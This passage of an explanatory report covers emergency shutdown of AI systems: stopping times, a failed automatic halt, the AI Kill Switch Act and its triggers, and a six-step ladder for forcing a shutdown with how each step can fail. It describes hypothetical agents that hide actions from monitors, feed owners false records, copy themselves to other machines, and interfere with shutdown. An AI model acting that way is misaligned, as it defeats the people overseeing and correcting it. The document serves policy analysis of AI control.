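| Halt | 35 seconds | 35,000 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 9 million |
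| Total | About 1 hour | 3.6 million | 2 hours 48 minutes | About 10 million |

The speed of 1,000 actions a second is an illustration, and a single research run would normally be far slower. If everything went to plan, halting would take about 1 percent of the stopping time. On 20 September, halting took most of the stopping time because the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued until someone stopped it by hand. Detection had worked well, and a person had seen the alert within 18 minutes. An emergency stop therefore needs regular tests, and the person who triggers it needs a separate way to confirm that the system has stopped.

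OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down. Stopping by default suits research, where an unnecessary stop only wastes time and computing, but not work that can't be stopped safely, such as monitoring hospital patients.

Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done. A payment may have reached a bank, and a program the model started on another company's computer may keep running.

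### Who may order a stop

Companies usually want to stop a fault once they discover it, but legislators worry that a company might hesitate because a shutdown would be expensive or embarrassing. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

The bill would require developers of the largest commercial AI systems to keep the technical ability to stop them, and to cut off particular users. It would also allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

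- The AI interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- Behaviour that nobody intended killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

A company would have 15 days to report such an incident after becoming aware of it. The report could help explain what went wrong, but the deadline is far too long for stopping a fast failure. Knight Capital's failure lasted 45 minutes, and the company lost an average of $100 million every ten minutes. Officials would have had about half an hour to hear that the losses had passed the threshold, consult two other departments and issue an order. The fourth kind of incident requires no deaths or losses, so it could let officials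 act earlier, but its definition is vague. It might cover an agent disobeying one instruction in a high-stakes setting, even if the consequences were trivial.

When a system fails quickly, the company's duty to maintain a working emergency stop matters more than the government's power to order a stop, because the company's staff can act within minutes. The bill doesn't say how quickly the emergency stop must work, though the department could set a limit in its rules.

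The bill favours speed once the secretary has issued an order. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

A mistaken shutdown order would also do harm. If a model handled a billion requests a day, a five-day shutdown would leave five billion unanswered, including some from hospitals and emergency services. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, along with smaller steps such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. Moving users to an earlier version would help only if that version doesn't have the same fault.

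Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which prompted it. The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if training the system used more than $100 million of computing. But the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

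In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends; otherwise he will have to introduce it again. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers still haven't made clear who should trigger a kill switch, what it should shut off and when its use is justified.

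### What an order can reach

An AI system can be stopped at several levels rather than by a single switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes stops ranging from the chips and buildings that run a model to the software and networks through which it acts. The owner of each level has the technical power to stop it, but may not be the model's developer. Blocking one internet address or disconnecting one chip affects few other people, while cutting off a whole data centre could stop services unrelated to the incident.

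Before issuing an order, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to end it is, who can take that step, and how to confirm that it worked. Each of these questions takes time to answer during a crisis. A company or government could answer some of them beforehand by keeping an up-to-date list of where each model runs and whom to call at night.

Cutting the electricity is often suggested as a last resort. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University, examined whether American officials could do it. They concluded that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They placed this step at the bottom of a list of six, each of which becomes relevant when the earlier ones fail:

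| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it from networks and cancel its logins, voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
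| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Network companies | There are many connections, and missing one is enough |
| Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Cutting grid power might not stop a model, because in two recent events data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on their own power. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it, so many smaller sites could do the job, and the right building could be hard to find. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts.

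One study of emergency shutdowns considers a company that rents computers for an AI agent. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and gives its owner false records, so the owner's monitoring detects nothing. The example uses a moderately dangerous agent on hardware that officials could locate, because in a national emergency they might ignore the legal obstacles to a shutdown. Nobody has yet tried such a shutdown, so the conclusion comes from an analysis of laws and equipment. It also assumes that the agent can't move elsewhere quickly. If the agent can copy itself to other machines faster than officials can issue an order, cutting the power won't stop it.

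These obstacles matter most when an AI resists or its operator refuses to cooperate. In an ordinary fault, the person responsible for the system can act at one of the first three steps, usually without anyone's permission. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. This criticism is only partly fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the means of stopping their own models. It is stronger where copies run on someone else's computers.

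### Approvals, monitors and delays

A person can't examine 1,000 actions a second, and the Bank of England's Breeden doubts that people could approve every action even at the pace of ordinary banking. A company could instead require approval only for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, about 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would need about four approvals, few enough for someone to consider each carefully.

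The same rule doesn't work for a large group of agents. At 1,000 actions a second, 0.8 percent means eight approvals a second. If each approval took ten seconds, 80 people would have to work without a break, and they would soon be approving requests by habit. The rule also requires something other than the agent to recognise which actions are irreversible, because an agent that doesn't realise a command will delete a backup won't ask before running it.

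Automated monitors can keep up with the agents, and they can approve or block actions as well as detect bad ones. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small number of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low in severity. Anthropic has a similar program that approves or denies some of Claude Code's permission requests in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

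If an agent takes 1,000 actions a second, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent raises four false alarms every second. That is tolerable if each one blocks a single action and the agent can try something else, so the monitor could block individual actions by itself. A full stop would need stronger evidence, such as a sudden rise in blocked actions, because the system could not keep running if every false alarm shut it down.

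A delay gives people time that they would otherwise not have. If a company holds an action for a fixed period before it takes effect, staff can still cancel it as long as:

time to detect + time to decide + time to halt < length of the delay

With OpenAI's targets, the left side comes to about 61 minutes, so a two-hour delay would be enough. In the 20 September incident it came to 168 minutes, so a two-hour delay would have let some of the actions through, and a three-hour delay would have stopped them all. No practical delay would have covered the months that passed before anyone noticed the Medicare incident. A delay is therefore useful only with a working monitor, and the company has to measure its own stopping time in drills before choosing a length. Automatic market pauses follow a similar principle, though they start only after prices have moved.

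Someone deciding whether to fire at an incoming missile can't delay the decision. For the Patriot missile system, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and better ways to identify friendly aircraft. Better identification would reduce false alarms, but a crew would still have only about a minute to recognise one.
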